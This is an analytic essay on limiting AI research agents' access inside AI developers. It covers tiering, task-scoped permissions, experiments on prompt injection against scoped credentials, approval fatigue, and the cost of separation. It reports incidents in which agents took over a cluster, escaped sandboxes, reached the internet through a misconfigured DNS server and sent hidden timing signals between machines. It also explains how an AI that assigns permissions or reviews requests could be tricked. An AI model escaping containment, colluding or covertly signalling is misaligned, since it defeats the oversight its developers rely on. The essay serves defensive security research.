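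Shlegeris expects research agents to need the kind of access engineers have and to be as numerous as customers. Fixed limits would then allow too much, and there would be too few people to review everything. In Shlegeris's experience, security staff at AI companies often imagine agents working through small, locked-down systems, as customers do, and so aren't preparing enough for agents that work like employees. Shlegeris is unsure how much access agents will need and thinks it very important to find out. Companies also have advantages over agents that they don't have over people, which is why Redwood studies ways to control agents.

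Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that an internal system can be allowed to do things no outside customer can, such as read private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Anthropic's statement in May suggests that access has grown quickly. But a company may give an agent broad access simply because broad access is easier to set up. OpenAI's agent could enter its owner's other containers but had no good reason to, so current permissions are a poor guide to what agents need.

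### Narrow roles and patient requests

The main reply to Shlegeris is that a company can divide the work. One agent might read part of the code, test changes in a sandbox and propose them for review. Another might be able to restart failed jobs but not edit code. Companies already divide people's access like this, often because they worry more about a junior programmer mistyping a command than about sabotage. Most don't give every programmer full control of every server, even though that would be faster.

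Agents may also accept restrictions that people wouldn't. An agent can request access to one database table, use it, give it up, and ask again a thousand times a day without getting bored or resentful. Much of employees' standing access exists to spare them this routine. Agents can also read the documentation for an unfamiliar system in seconds, so a specialist agent needs less background access than a new employee would.

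People, another agent, or fixed rules must still decide each access request. Human reviewers create the kind of delay that the company adopted agents to remove. An agent reviewer is in Tier 0 if it can approve access to an oversight system. Fixed rules are fast and leave no reviewer for an agent to persuade, but someone has to predict what access each kind of task will need, which is hardest for open-ended research.

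Dividing roles also works less well if the agents cooperate. An accountant and an electrician would have trouble agreeing on a plan to cheat their client, but copies of one model may do so easily. OpenAI's agents cooperated readily in July. Splitting broad permissions among ten agents doesn't help if the ten together can still reach a monitor.

A deeper disagreement is about memory. Some people think agents will need to remember weeks of work on a project, as an employee does, to be worth much as researchers. If so, a team of short-lived specialists would lose much of the benefit. A long-lived agent would also tend to collect permissions as its project moved between systems, unless something revoked them.

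Under tiering, an agent could have an engineer's broad access to Tier 1 and still have no more power over Tier 0 than a customer has over Facebook's servers. Shlegeris's argument counts against tiering only where research requires control over identity services, monitors or other Tier 0 systems. Repairing a training job doesn't require such control, but rewriting the software that isolates jobs from one another may. Anthropic has let agents affect more internal services while reducing the number of accounts that can reach its weights, so it evidently thinks broad access to some systems is compatible with tighter control of others.

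### What would settle the disagreement

The most useful measurement would be the share of real research tasks that agents complete with narrow permissions, compared with the share of the same tasks they complete with broad ones. Researchers have begun to run such experiments, though on simpler tasks than a developer's own.

Narrow permissions are most likely to fail on long tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that each step of a task has a 1% chance of needing a permission the agent lacks, independently of the other steps. The agent would finish a 10-step task without requesting more access about 90% of the time (0.99^10), but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Reaching 90% on the longer task would require cutting the chance per step to about 0.1%. In practice, the drop would probably be less steep, because an agent that needs one unexpected system often needs it repeatedly.

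An interruption takes little staff time if a rule can settle it. Suppose agents attempt 10,000 tasks a day, each unfinished task produces one request, rules settle 90% of requests, and people spend five minutes on each of the rest.

| Tasks finished with the initial permissions | Requests per day | Requests that reach a person | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 50 | About 4 hours |
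| 70% | 3,000 | 300 | 25 hours |

One person could handle the requests in the first row in half a day, while the requests in the second row would take three people working full time. A large developer could manage either workload. The system would fail if rules could settle only a few of the requests, or if staff began to approve requests without reading them.

An average success rate could also hide the tasks that matter most for security. If 95% of tasks succeed with narrow access and the rest are all repairs to the scheduler or the network, the result would support narrow access for ordinary research but not for infrastructure work. Researchers should therefore report results by the kind of system involved and count the tasks that needed access to anything in Tier 0.

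Developers could learn a lot without an experiment by comparing each agent's permissions with the ones it used over the past few months. Permissions that an agent never used in a successful task are good candidates for removal. But relying on this comparison alone would mean removing permissions that agents need only in rare emergencies and keeping ones they used for convenience when a safer route existed.

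### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can't run these comparisons because they don't have the logs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions that developers should answer about the models they use for privileged internal work. These include how long agents run without human steering, which uses the company prohibits, and what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. The paper suggests that developers publish a summary and share sensitive details privately with regulators or trusted reviewers.

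Their list includes a question about which employees can use internal models, but none that directly asks which systems those models can reach. The closest question is about prohibited uses, and their examples include access to clusters of AI chips and putting code into production without supervision. A company could answer every question truthfully without revealing that an agent's token gives access to the monitor's secrets store.

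California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to submit confidential quarterly summaries. But Kwon and Casper found in January 2026 that neither law gives regulators an independent way to verify the summaries, which don't have to include the underlying test data. Some duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines that word. California protects certain employees who report problems, but New York's law does not.

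The European Union's AI Act exempts research and development, but the boundary between exempt research and ordinary internal use is unclear. A proposed federal law in the United States would let regulators request a developer's code and model weights, but they would first have to know which developer to ask. The proposal also defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so its enforcement wouldn't cover a system used only by staff.

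Under all of these rules, reporting can lag behind changes in access. An agent can gain a path to a monitor as soon as someone adds a permission, but that path might not appear in a quarterly summary for months. Charnock and colleagues recommend a new report every 90 days or after any significant change in internal use, whichever comes first. It would be sensible to count a newly discovered path from an agent to an oversight system as a significant change.

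A company can publish a lot and still keep much private, as Anthropic's risk reports show. The contents list of the February 2026 report includes sections on model weight security and Claude Code monitoring, and one appendix that the company redacted entirely. In April, Anthropic said it would show redacted text to an internal team that tests its arguments, to technical employees more broadly, and to some outside reviewers.

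Outside reviewers can find things that readers of a public report can't. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* could draw on five passages missing from the public version of the February report and on answers to more than two dozen questions. Access to working systems is even more useful. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. They also report that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal risks across several companies.

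Public officials have had less success requesting information by letter. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during outside tests, US Representative Greg Casar sent the company a list of questions. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered several of them, including whether it could now confirm that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones.

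A developer could give outsiders much stronger evidence, without publishing a map of its network, by letting a reviewer search its real permissions for paths from agents' accounts to oversight systems. It could then publish the number of paths found, the date of the search, and how many paths have since been closed. The reviewer would need to check that the data was complete, since a missing account could hide a path. Testing a sample of real agent tokens against the monitors, log storage and secrets stores could also catch mistakes like the one with Microsoft's consumer key.

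## Experiments on limiting permissions to one task

Tiers determine what an agent may never access, but not which permissions it should have at a given moment. An agent that repairs the cluster could keep all its Tier 1 permissions while correcting a spelling mistake in a log message. Task scoping limits an agent's permissions to those its current task requires and removes them when the task ends.

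In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included least privilege among their design principles for secure computers, meaning that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Companies have mostly assigned permissions by job role instead, so an accountant gets whatever accountants might need in a year. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) attributes this to the time other people would have to spend changing a person's permissions for every task. Much of the access granted by role goes unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a security vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions.

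An agent's task usually arrives as text, so software can read it and work out the permissions in moments.

### A classifier that reads the task

Noyan's system gives an agent a permission only if three checks allow it. The first is the role ceiling, a fixed list of permissions for each department. The second is a classifier, a small language model that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. The third is a set of prohibitions that keep an agent from holding both permissions in a dangerous pair, such as reading a database and making web requests, unless company policy lets that department do both.

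The dataset contained 600 synthetic task descriptions from six departments of an imaginary company, each labeled with which of 15 permissions the task needed. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100. Each permission counts for one to three points depending on its risk, and all 15 total 31 points.

| Arrangement | Share of points removed | Tasks missing a permission they need |
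|---|---|---|
| Every permission for every task | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three checks | 84.4% | 23% |

The 84.4% is close to the limit for a perfect classifier, which could have removed at most about 86% because the tasks needed the rest. With all three checks, an agent held 4.85 points' worth of permissions on average, of which only about half a point was excess. Removing permissions that a task needed also raises the score, so it means little without the last column.

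Before running the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they need and have a precision of at least 90%, meaning that tasks need at least 90% of the permissions it grants. No version of the classifier met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model that Noyan prompted with six examples instead of training, left only 11% of tasks without a needed permission at one setting. But it gave unnecessary permissions to 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small classifier at the same setting.

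The prohibitions had no effect when applied after the small classifier, because it never granted a forbidden pair of permissions. Noyan then removed the classifier to test how well the prohibitions worked as a backup. In three departments, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the points in the role ceiling but also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair and were blocked only because their department's role included both. Noyan suggests enforcing the prohibitions only when an agent tries to use the second permission, but did not test this.

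The evaluation measures how much the limits would reduce a hijacked agent's permissions. Because all 600 descriptions were of legitimate tasks, it doesn't show how many attacks the limits would block.

### What happens when an agent obeys an attacker

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested attacks on five small models in 128 scenarios where a file, message or other content included planted instructions. Each time a model chose an action, Hagverdiyev submitted the identical request with a broad credential and with three kinds of task-scoped credential, so a model could not behave better under one credential by luck.

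Harmful actions succeeded in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases with the broad credential, depending on the model, and in none with the scoped credentials. The models were just as easy to fool, since they made 2,054 requests outside the task, but the services refused them.

That zero was nearly guaranteed by the definitions, because an action counted as harmful only if it was outside the task's list of permitted actions, and the scoped credentials blocked everything outside that list. The experiment shows that the enforcement worked, but it didn't test the hard part, which is writing the lists, because Hagverdiyev supplied them. The services refused no permitted requests, though the main experiment didn't check whether the agents finished their tasks correctly. A smaller test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as banking and booking travel. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions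 and in none with scoped permissions. The agents completed five tasks with broad permissions and six with scoped ones, but so few completed tasks are weak evidence about whether scoping makes agents less productive.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) narrows an agent's permissions automatically at each step. The system labels read-only tools as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. The agent normally keeps all its low-risk tools. It gets a high-risk tool only for a step in which it requests one, and a second model must approve the call after reading a summary of the task so far. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded less often than against an unprotected agent, and the protected agent completed more of its tasks. The system took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much to run.

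The default labels would be a poor fit for an AI developer, because reading can be as dangerous as writing, as it was in the Hugging Face intrusion. Betser and colleagues let users change the labels, so a developer could label every file that might hold a credential as high-risk.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system that goes further and checks the details of each action. An ordinary permission can let an agent transfer money, but can't limit it to paying a quarter of a particular credit card balance. Under PAuth, the user signs the task description and the agent sends it to the services involved. Each service uses a language model to translate the description into a short program, then uses the program to work out exactly what request to expect. If the card company reports a balance of $1,200, it signs that figure so that the agent can't alter it.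 The bank then accepts a payment of $300. If the agent requests a payment of $301 instead, the bank asks the user.

PAuth let all 100 fully specified tasks run without interruption. It stopped all 634 requests that deviated from those tasks and asked the user whether to allow them. The researchers wrote those requests themselves. People often approve such prompts. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of a coding agent's permission prompts.

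When Sharma and colleagues kept the benchmark's original wording, only 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question to the user. The others left out details or referred to something the agent had to look up. PAuth can't predict a value that depends on how a model interprets a file, so it passes requests involving such values to the user. Debugging consists largely of such requests, because the agent's next step depends on what it finds in the logs.

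### Putting a price on permissions

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose elastic least privilege, a system for agents whose needs change during a task. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each borrowed permission expires after a fixed time. Borrowing also uses up a budget that refills slowly, and the agent loses all its borrowed permissions if the budget runs out. Some combinations are forbidden regardless of the remaining budget. For example, an agent that has handled both untrusted text and sensitive data can't get permission to send data out in the same session, even after giving up its access to the sensitive data.

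The price per minute is

*s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …),

with one term for each borrowed permission. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps asking for more. The multiplier *s* is 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. With one of three forbidden elements present, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3.

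Suppose an agent has read public bug reports, which count as untrusted text, and now has to fix a broken build. Reading the code uses 1.5 points a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second forbidden element, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 points a minute. The agent knows these rates in advance, so it has a reason to find the fault first and borrow write access only for the repair. In the researchers' illustration, this uses 93 points, while borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start uses 240.

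The budget limits the agent even if it ignores how many points permissions require. An agent that starts with 600 points and gains five a minute can't use more than 900 in its first hour unless its owner adds some. But the budget limits how long an agent holds permissions, and Parkinson and colleagues concede that a leak can take only seconds. So a credential as powerful as the one that gave access to Hugging Face's clusters is better kept out of the agent's reach.

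The proposal includes an illustrative simulation but no experiment. The same three researchers and Mauro Vallati later tested one part of it in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026). They examined whether agents choose less powerful tools if they can see how powerful each tool is. They ran eight models through 544 scenarios, each offering three ordinary tools and three with much broader powers than necessary. Any of the six could do the job, but the first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error. A second call worked.

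In some runs, each tool's description included a label such as "administer, cost 9/10". In others, the agent got an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry ordinary tools first. The experiment enforced nothing, so agents were free to ignore both. The labels had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B:

| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
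|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The privilege labels halved the first figure but barely changed the second. The agent usually tried all the ordinary tools once, got three errors, and then used a powerful tool. Labels that gave an irrelevant fact, the tool's response time, didn't reduce early use of powerful tools in any model, so the content of the privilege labels mattered.

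Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of scenarios, even without help. It often stopped after three errors and reported the problem, so it finished 19.9% of the tasks. A security team might prefer that behavior, but a researcher waiting for it to fix a training job probably wouldn't.

The researchers also tested two small Qwen models without tool errors, and found that errors caused most of their use of powerful tools. The models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios when everything worked, and in 70.4% and 87.7% when the ordinary tools failed at first. This is a bad sign for research agents, because people often use them when something has failed. The scenarios used simulated tools and lasted at most five turns, and the models were older than the ones developers now use. The results justify testing for this problem in repair work, but they don't show how common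 it is there.

### Permissions for analyzing a training log

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why the loss in training run 4127 jumped on Tuesday night and to write a one-page summary. (The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are.) A permission system could derive this list from the request:

| Permission | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the run's logs and settings | Grant | They probably contain the cause |
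| Read the version of the code the run used | Grant | A recent change may explain the jump |
| Run scripts in a sandbox without internet access | Grant | The agent has to search and plot the logs |
| Create one summary file | Grant | The researcher asked for it |
| Read other runs' logs | Wait for a request | The agent may need them for comparison |
| Restart the run or edit its code | Refuse | The researcher asked for an explanation only |
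| Read the monitors' secrets or change alerts | Always refuse | They belong to Tier 0 |

The developer could verify the list with a method from *Aletheia* (2026), which removes a permission, reruns a coding task, and checks whether the task's tests still pass. A log analysis has no such tests, but the developer could use past failures with known causes. If agents still find the cause without reading the code, they don't need permission to read it for similar problems.

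Sometimes a task has no single smallest list of permissions. If a faulty machine caused the jump, the agent might learn this from either the machine's system log or a hardware monitoring service. It needs access to only one of them, but the system log may also reveal other researchers' jobs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found more than one smallest list for about 30% to 33% of tasks that used Microsoft Graph, a service for reaching company data, and for 3.2% of tasks that used Google's services. It recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

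The researcher might write, "Last night's run looks wrong, can you sort it out?" Several runs may have been active, and "sort it out" could mean explain, restart or rewrite. Granting permissions for every possible meaning would let the agent change several people's work, while guessing one meaning may leave it without the access it needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark found leading models make both kinds of mistake when they set permissions. It would be safer to start with read access to the researcher's own runs and ask the researcher before allowing any changes.

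The effect of malicious text depends on where it appears. If an attacker plants a line in the log telling the agent to copy a storage key to an outside address, the attempt fails because the system set the agent's permissions before the agent read the log. But if the researcher pastes a stranger's bug report into the request, the attacker's words become part of the task description, and the system may then classify the storage key as necessary for the task. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much access in this case, which leaves only the fixed limits to stop the agent.

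Even a perfect list wouldn't prevent a hijacked agent from writing a false summary. The agent could blame the wrong line of code, and the researcher might then damage the training program while trying to fix it.

### Letting AI assign the permissions

Buck Shlegeris has argued that AI could make such detailed permissions practical. SELinux, a set of security tools for Linux, already allows very fine limits on what each program can do, but Shlegeris says almost nobody outside the military uses it because it is so tedious to configure. Someone might have to write a hundred lines of permissions for one script, run the script, find out which permission was missing, and try again, but an AI system could do this quickly.

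Noyan's results give this some support. The small classifier took about 14 minutes to train on a single chip and was about as accurate overall as Claude Haiku 4.5. But besides writing the rules, security engineers often have to redesign a job so that it needs fewer permissions, then persuade colleagues to work differently. AI may help with the redesign, but colleagues might still resist the change.

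The more serious objection is that an AI system that assigns permissions becomes a target. Someone who fools it could get as much access as a thief with an administrator's account, and the approval would look ordinary in the logs. Shlegeris's argument sets aside the possibility that the AI is trying to undermine security, but its judgment can fail even without such intentions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* cites Anthropic's report that a classifier meant to catch agents exceeding their instructions missed 17% of 52 such actions.

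The danger of letting an AI system assign permissions depends on the most it can grant. If it can create any permission, it belongs in Tier 0, like an agent that approves access requests. If it can only choose from a list fixed by people, an attacker who tricks it can get at most the permissions on that list. Noyan's role ceilings and the owner's limit in elastic least privilege both work this way. As long as nothing on the list leads to Tier 0, the assigning system can stay in Tier 1, and its mistakes can't give an agent control over the monitors. AI-managed permissions are therefore much safer in a network that already has tiers. The system must not be able to change the list, or an attacker could trick it into adding permissions.

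### How close the tests come to research work

The experiments measured different things, so their results are hard to compare. A test of research agents would need at least these measures:

| Measure | Why it matters | Closest existing result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks refused a permission they need | Shows how much legitimate work stops | 23% in Noyan's full system |
| Unnecessary permissions granted | Shows what a hijacked agent could use | About half a point out of 31 in Noyan's test |
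| Tasks finished correctly | An agent can make only permitted requests and still get the wrong answer | AgentDojo scores from Betser and colleagues |
| Requests that reach a person, and bad ones the person approves | Shows whether approval is a real check | 29 of 100 originally worded tasks for Sharma and colleagues, who didn't test people's decisions |
| Success of attackers who know the limits | Attackers will adapt | None |
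| Amount of access held, multiplied by time | A permission held for a minute exposes less than one held all week | Proposed by Parkinson and colleagues but not yet measured |
| Access that all the agents hold together | Agents can share what they have | None |

The tasks were also short. Only 26 of the 100 tasks in the PAuth test took five or more tool calls, and in Noyan's evaluation no agent carried out the tasks. A research agent may work for hours and find out halfway through that it needs access to another system. Permissions worked out from the first request are least reliable in that situation. Elastic least privilege is designed for such cases, but nobody has tested the full design.

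None of the experiments used a real shared cluster. Unlike simulated services, which accept or refuse requests exactly as their designers intended, real services have flaws. OpenAI's package store had one in July. Permission to install packages would have looked like the minimum the agents' task required, so a task classifier would have had good reason to grant it.

The experiments provide even less evidence about groups of agents. Parisel observes that existing work on agents' permissions mostly covers single agents, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which reviews 89 sources, lists limits on combined access among the main unsolved problems. Elastic least privilege makes an agent share its budget and history with any helpers it creates, but it can't track information that passes to an unrelated agent. For example, one agent could copy private data to a shared store,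 and another with internet access could send it out.

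## What separation costs researchers and security teams

Tighter boundaries disrupt research in ways that a benchmark of short tasks can't measure. Researchers wait while engineers rebuild the services they depend on, and expensive chips may sit idle. OpenAI went through this in the summer of 2026 and published some figures.

### OpenAI's computing before and after the restrictions

On July 20, the day after agents took over a cluster in its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, later restoring it with significant additional restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This kind of training relies heavily on sandboxes because the model needs a safe place to run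 code when a task involves it.

Other research continued where possible. Engineers reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume, and moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then.

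On August 7, OpenAI also required Astra, a model it had not yet released, to run in higher-security environments because there was preliminary evidence that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%. Other models' allocation rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

These percentages give the relative amounts of computing. If Astra-class models started with 100 units, they lost 59.2, and other models gained 85% of that, or about 50. Those 50 units were a 17.2% increase, so the other models started with about 293.

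| Models | Before August 7 | Following week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 100 | 41 | −59.2% |
| All others | 293 | 343 | +17.2% |
| Total | 393 | 384 | About −2% |

Research may have slowed by much more than 2%, even though the chips stayed in use. Researchers had chosen to spend that computing on Astra, so the replacement work was probably worth less to them. If an hour of computing on Astra was worth twice as much as an hour on another model, the value of the week's work fell by about 14%. Nobody has published the real ratio. The figures also leave out the time engineers spent moving jobs, and they cover only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed.

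The effects of the individual changes are also hard to separate. Within a few weeks, OpenAI rebuilt its sandboxes, cut network access, expanded its monitoring and began requiring stronger evidence that models were behaving as intended. It also stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the July attacks. The August 7 comparison seems easier to interpret because the new rules targeted one model, but its starting point was unusual because most of Astra's computing between July 20 and August 6 went to testing the new safeguards. Part of the 59.2% drop could therefore be due to some of those tests finishing.

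OpenAI could learn more by using its own records to compare how long similar projects took before and after moving to the new environments, since jobs moved at different times. The order wasn't random, so the comparison could be biased, but completed experiments and days spent waiting would still track research progress more closely than chip allocation does.

Most of the July and August restrictions isolated risky jobs from the internet and from other systems. The figures therefore don't measure the burden of giving monitors, logs and identity services their own tier, which might affect researchers much less.

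Weak boundaries also delay research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that on September 20 a model got online during a training run through a misconfigured DNS server, which translates website names into addresses. OpenAI then paused its top training work for 11 days. The two pauses total about 25 days, and both followed containment failures. A developer that strengthens its boundaries before an incident can presumably move jobs gradually, without stopping so many at once.

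OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though this varies a lot between workloads. Checking a permission takes very little computing by comparison, but setting it correctly takes staff time, which is the larger burden.

### Fewer questions inside a firm boundary

A boundary can also save people time by reducing how often an agent needs their approval. By default, Claude Code asks its user before running a command or changing a file, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts. Most of the requests may have been fine, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew, a problem known as approval fatigue.

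Anthropic responded by adding a sandbox, where the agent can read files and change those in its workspace but has no network access by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

The prompts disappear because the sandbox limits the worst that a command can do. Without it, a user approving a script has to consider whether it might send private files to a stranger. A sandbox that blocks network access removes that concern. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the product's documentation, describes this as defining boundaries upfront instead of asking about each command. Someone who would have seen 100 prompts now sees about 16 and can give each one more thought.

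The 84% figure measures only interruptions. An agent that gives up because it can't reach the network also produces fewer prompts, so a developer would need to check how many tasks the agent still completes.

The saving also depends on what the agent does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. An agent that analyzes training logs could spend all day inside such a sandbox, while one that repairs the cluster would have to cross the boundary constantly.

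Anthropic's auto mode is for people who find both prompts and sandboxes too burdensome. A classifier reviews the riskier actions in the user's place. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 harmless calls would get about two mistaken refusals, and it can usually recover from each by trying another approach. But the same classifier missed 17% of actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Anthropic warns against using it to replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, which would include anything in Tier 0.

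### What a sealed machine hides

Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant, runs the agent's code in a virtual machine so that the agent can't reach the rest of the user's computer. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why their endpoint detection software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. The isolation that contained the agent also kept out the security software, which could detect only a single opaque program.

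Anthropic's remedy is to let administrators retrieve event logs afterward, though it concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A developer that wants live monitoring could put a sensor inside each virtual machine, but its reports would be reliable only until an agent took over the machine. A sensor outside is harder for an agent to reach but detects less, mainly network traffic and the machine's use of memory and processors. Using both would be better than using either alone. The inner sensor's credential should permit only submitting reports, in case an agent steals the credential.

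The virtual machine also made Cowork less reliable. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so if the machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and left only code execution inside. Now, when the machine fails, the agent can still respond to the user and help find the fault. Anthropic says the change barely affected security because the virtual machine still restricts the code. Redwood's design for research agents also separates the agent's loop from code execution in this way.

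### Locked out during an outage

Strict access controls can delay the people trying to fix a problem. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, had a major outage of about two hours and ten minutes on November 18, 2025, and a shorter one on December 5. Faulty configuration changes caused both. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says that both times, the company's own security systems prevented staff from accessing the tools they needed for the repair.

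Some of those tools also depended on the network that had failed. Customers had a similar problem in November, because the login page for Cloudflare's dashboard relied on a Cloudflare service that was down. Customers who weren't already signed in and had no token for making changes another way couldn't adjust their settings. The outages show that such lockouts cause delays, but Cloudflare doesn't estimate how many minutes they added.

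Cloudflare had emergency "break glass" procedures, but only a handful of people could use them, and they gave access to few tools. By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services. It tested them in a drill with more than 200 people, because emergency procedures that nobody has practiced may fail when needed.

An AI developer has to treat such routes as attack paths. An account that can bypass the usual approvals for an oversight system belongs in Tier 0, however rarely anyone uses it. An agent might also cause, even by accident, the emergency that leads someone to open the route. In July, agents used OpenAI's package store heavily enough to crash it.

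The developer can reduce the conflict by requiring fewer approvals to stop a job than to restore the cluster. One person on call should be able to pause a research job alone, because a mistaken pause wastes some computing time. Giving an agent administrator rights over the cluster in the middle of the night could do far more damage, so it should require a second person's approval, even if the cluster stays down a little longer.

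Slow responses can have causes other than separation. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's September incident, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. The article does not attribute the failure to access restrictions.

### Exceptions that outlast their purpose

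People who run into a restriction every day look for ways to avoid it. Anthropic found that many Claude Code users had set blanket rules for convenience, such as allowing every shell command without a prompt. Such a rule may save a few clicks on one task, but it stays in force for later tasks unless someone removes it.

These rules would have let the commands that could do the most damage bypass auto mode's classifier. Claude Code therefore drops the broad rules it recognizes when a user turns auto mode on, and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic admits that its list of dangerous rules is bound to be incomplete.

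Claude Code's users differ from research cluster administrators, and no AI developer appears to have published a count of its own outdated exceptions. But older break-ins suggest that administrators also leave outdated exceptions in place. DigiNotar's firewall was full of exceptions, and Microsoft's old test application still had its corporate privileges when intruders found it.

Some exceptions are necessary. OpenAI's August plan let some research jobs fetch live web pages if staff approved. In October, the company ended live web access for all training of its most advanced models. Constantin reports that full isolation still wasn't possible, because tests needed some outside connections to run and to let people watch them.

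A sensible rule is to give every exception an owner and an expiry date. When an exception expires, anyone who still needs it has to request it again and explain why. Even a temporary exception calls for a new search for attack paths.

### Paying for two of everything

Separation often means running a second copy of a service that people used to share. OpenAI's models now browse a cached copy of the web during frontier training, and someone has to collect that copy, store it and keep it reasonably up to date. Research that depends on last week's news may have to wait until the copy is next updated.

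Duplicating services can limit the damage from a bad update, but it makes updates harder to manage. Cloudflare has begun running independent copies of some services for different groups of customers, and it updates the copy for free customers first. If an update to Workers, its system for running customers' programs, breaks something, the fault should now affect only a small percentage of free customers before software detects it and reverses the change. But each update has to go through the copies in stages, and Cloudflare started that process more than 50 times in one week for Workers alone. A company without good automation would struggle to keep up, and a copy that misses its security updates can become the easiest way in for attackers.

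The boundaries also need testing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack its new defenses, which took hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents escaped from the small virtual machines that serve as sandboxes, and others sent hidden signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects and added monitoring for the signals. It expects future models to find more flaws, so the testing and repair work will recur.

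### Separating everything or only the core

A developer could impose strict boundaries between all its teams and services, or only around a core of oversight systems, model weights and identity services. Suppose 40 research teams use four shared services: a package store, a build system, a secrets store and a scheduler. Giving every team its own set would mean running 160 services, compared with eight if all the research teams shared one set and the core had another.

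| | Strict separation everywhere | Strict separation around the core |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday research | Sharing code or data between teams may need approval | Mostly unchanged, except for work on weights |
| Emergency repairs | Staff may need several kinds of emergency access | Research systems stay easy to repair |
| Harm from one hijacked agent | Mostly limited to one team | Could affect many teams' experiments |
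| Effect of a missed path | May expose one more team | May expose every monitor |

Separating only the core is cheaper, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the package store the agents went through would have been outside the core. Agents could still ruin training data or copy one another's work. Even a small core can be expensive to maintain, which is partly why Microsoft stopped recommending a separate forest for administrators.

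OpenAI has set its strictest boundaries according to how dangerous the work is. In August, its highest level of security applied to workloads involving Astra or cyber models, and to other cyber-related work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also describes different controls for different stages, with sandboxes during research and close monitoring once staff use a model internally. This approach limits the most capable agents, but an agent in a less restricted job may still have a path to a monitor. A developer can keep every agent out of the core and also cut the riskiest jobs off from the internet and shared services. Ordinary research could then continue with fairly broad access to Tier 1.

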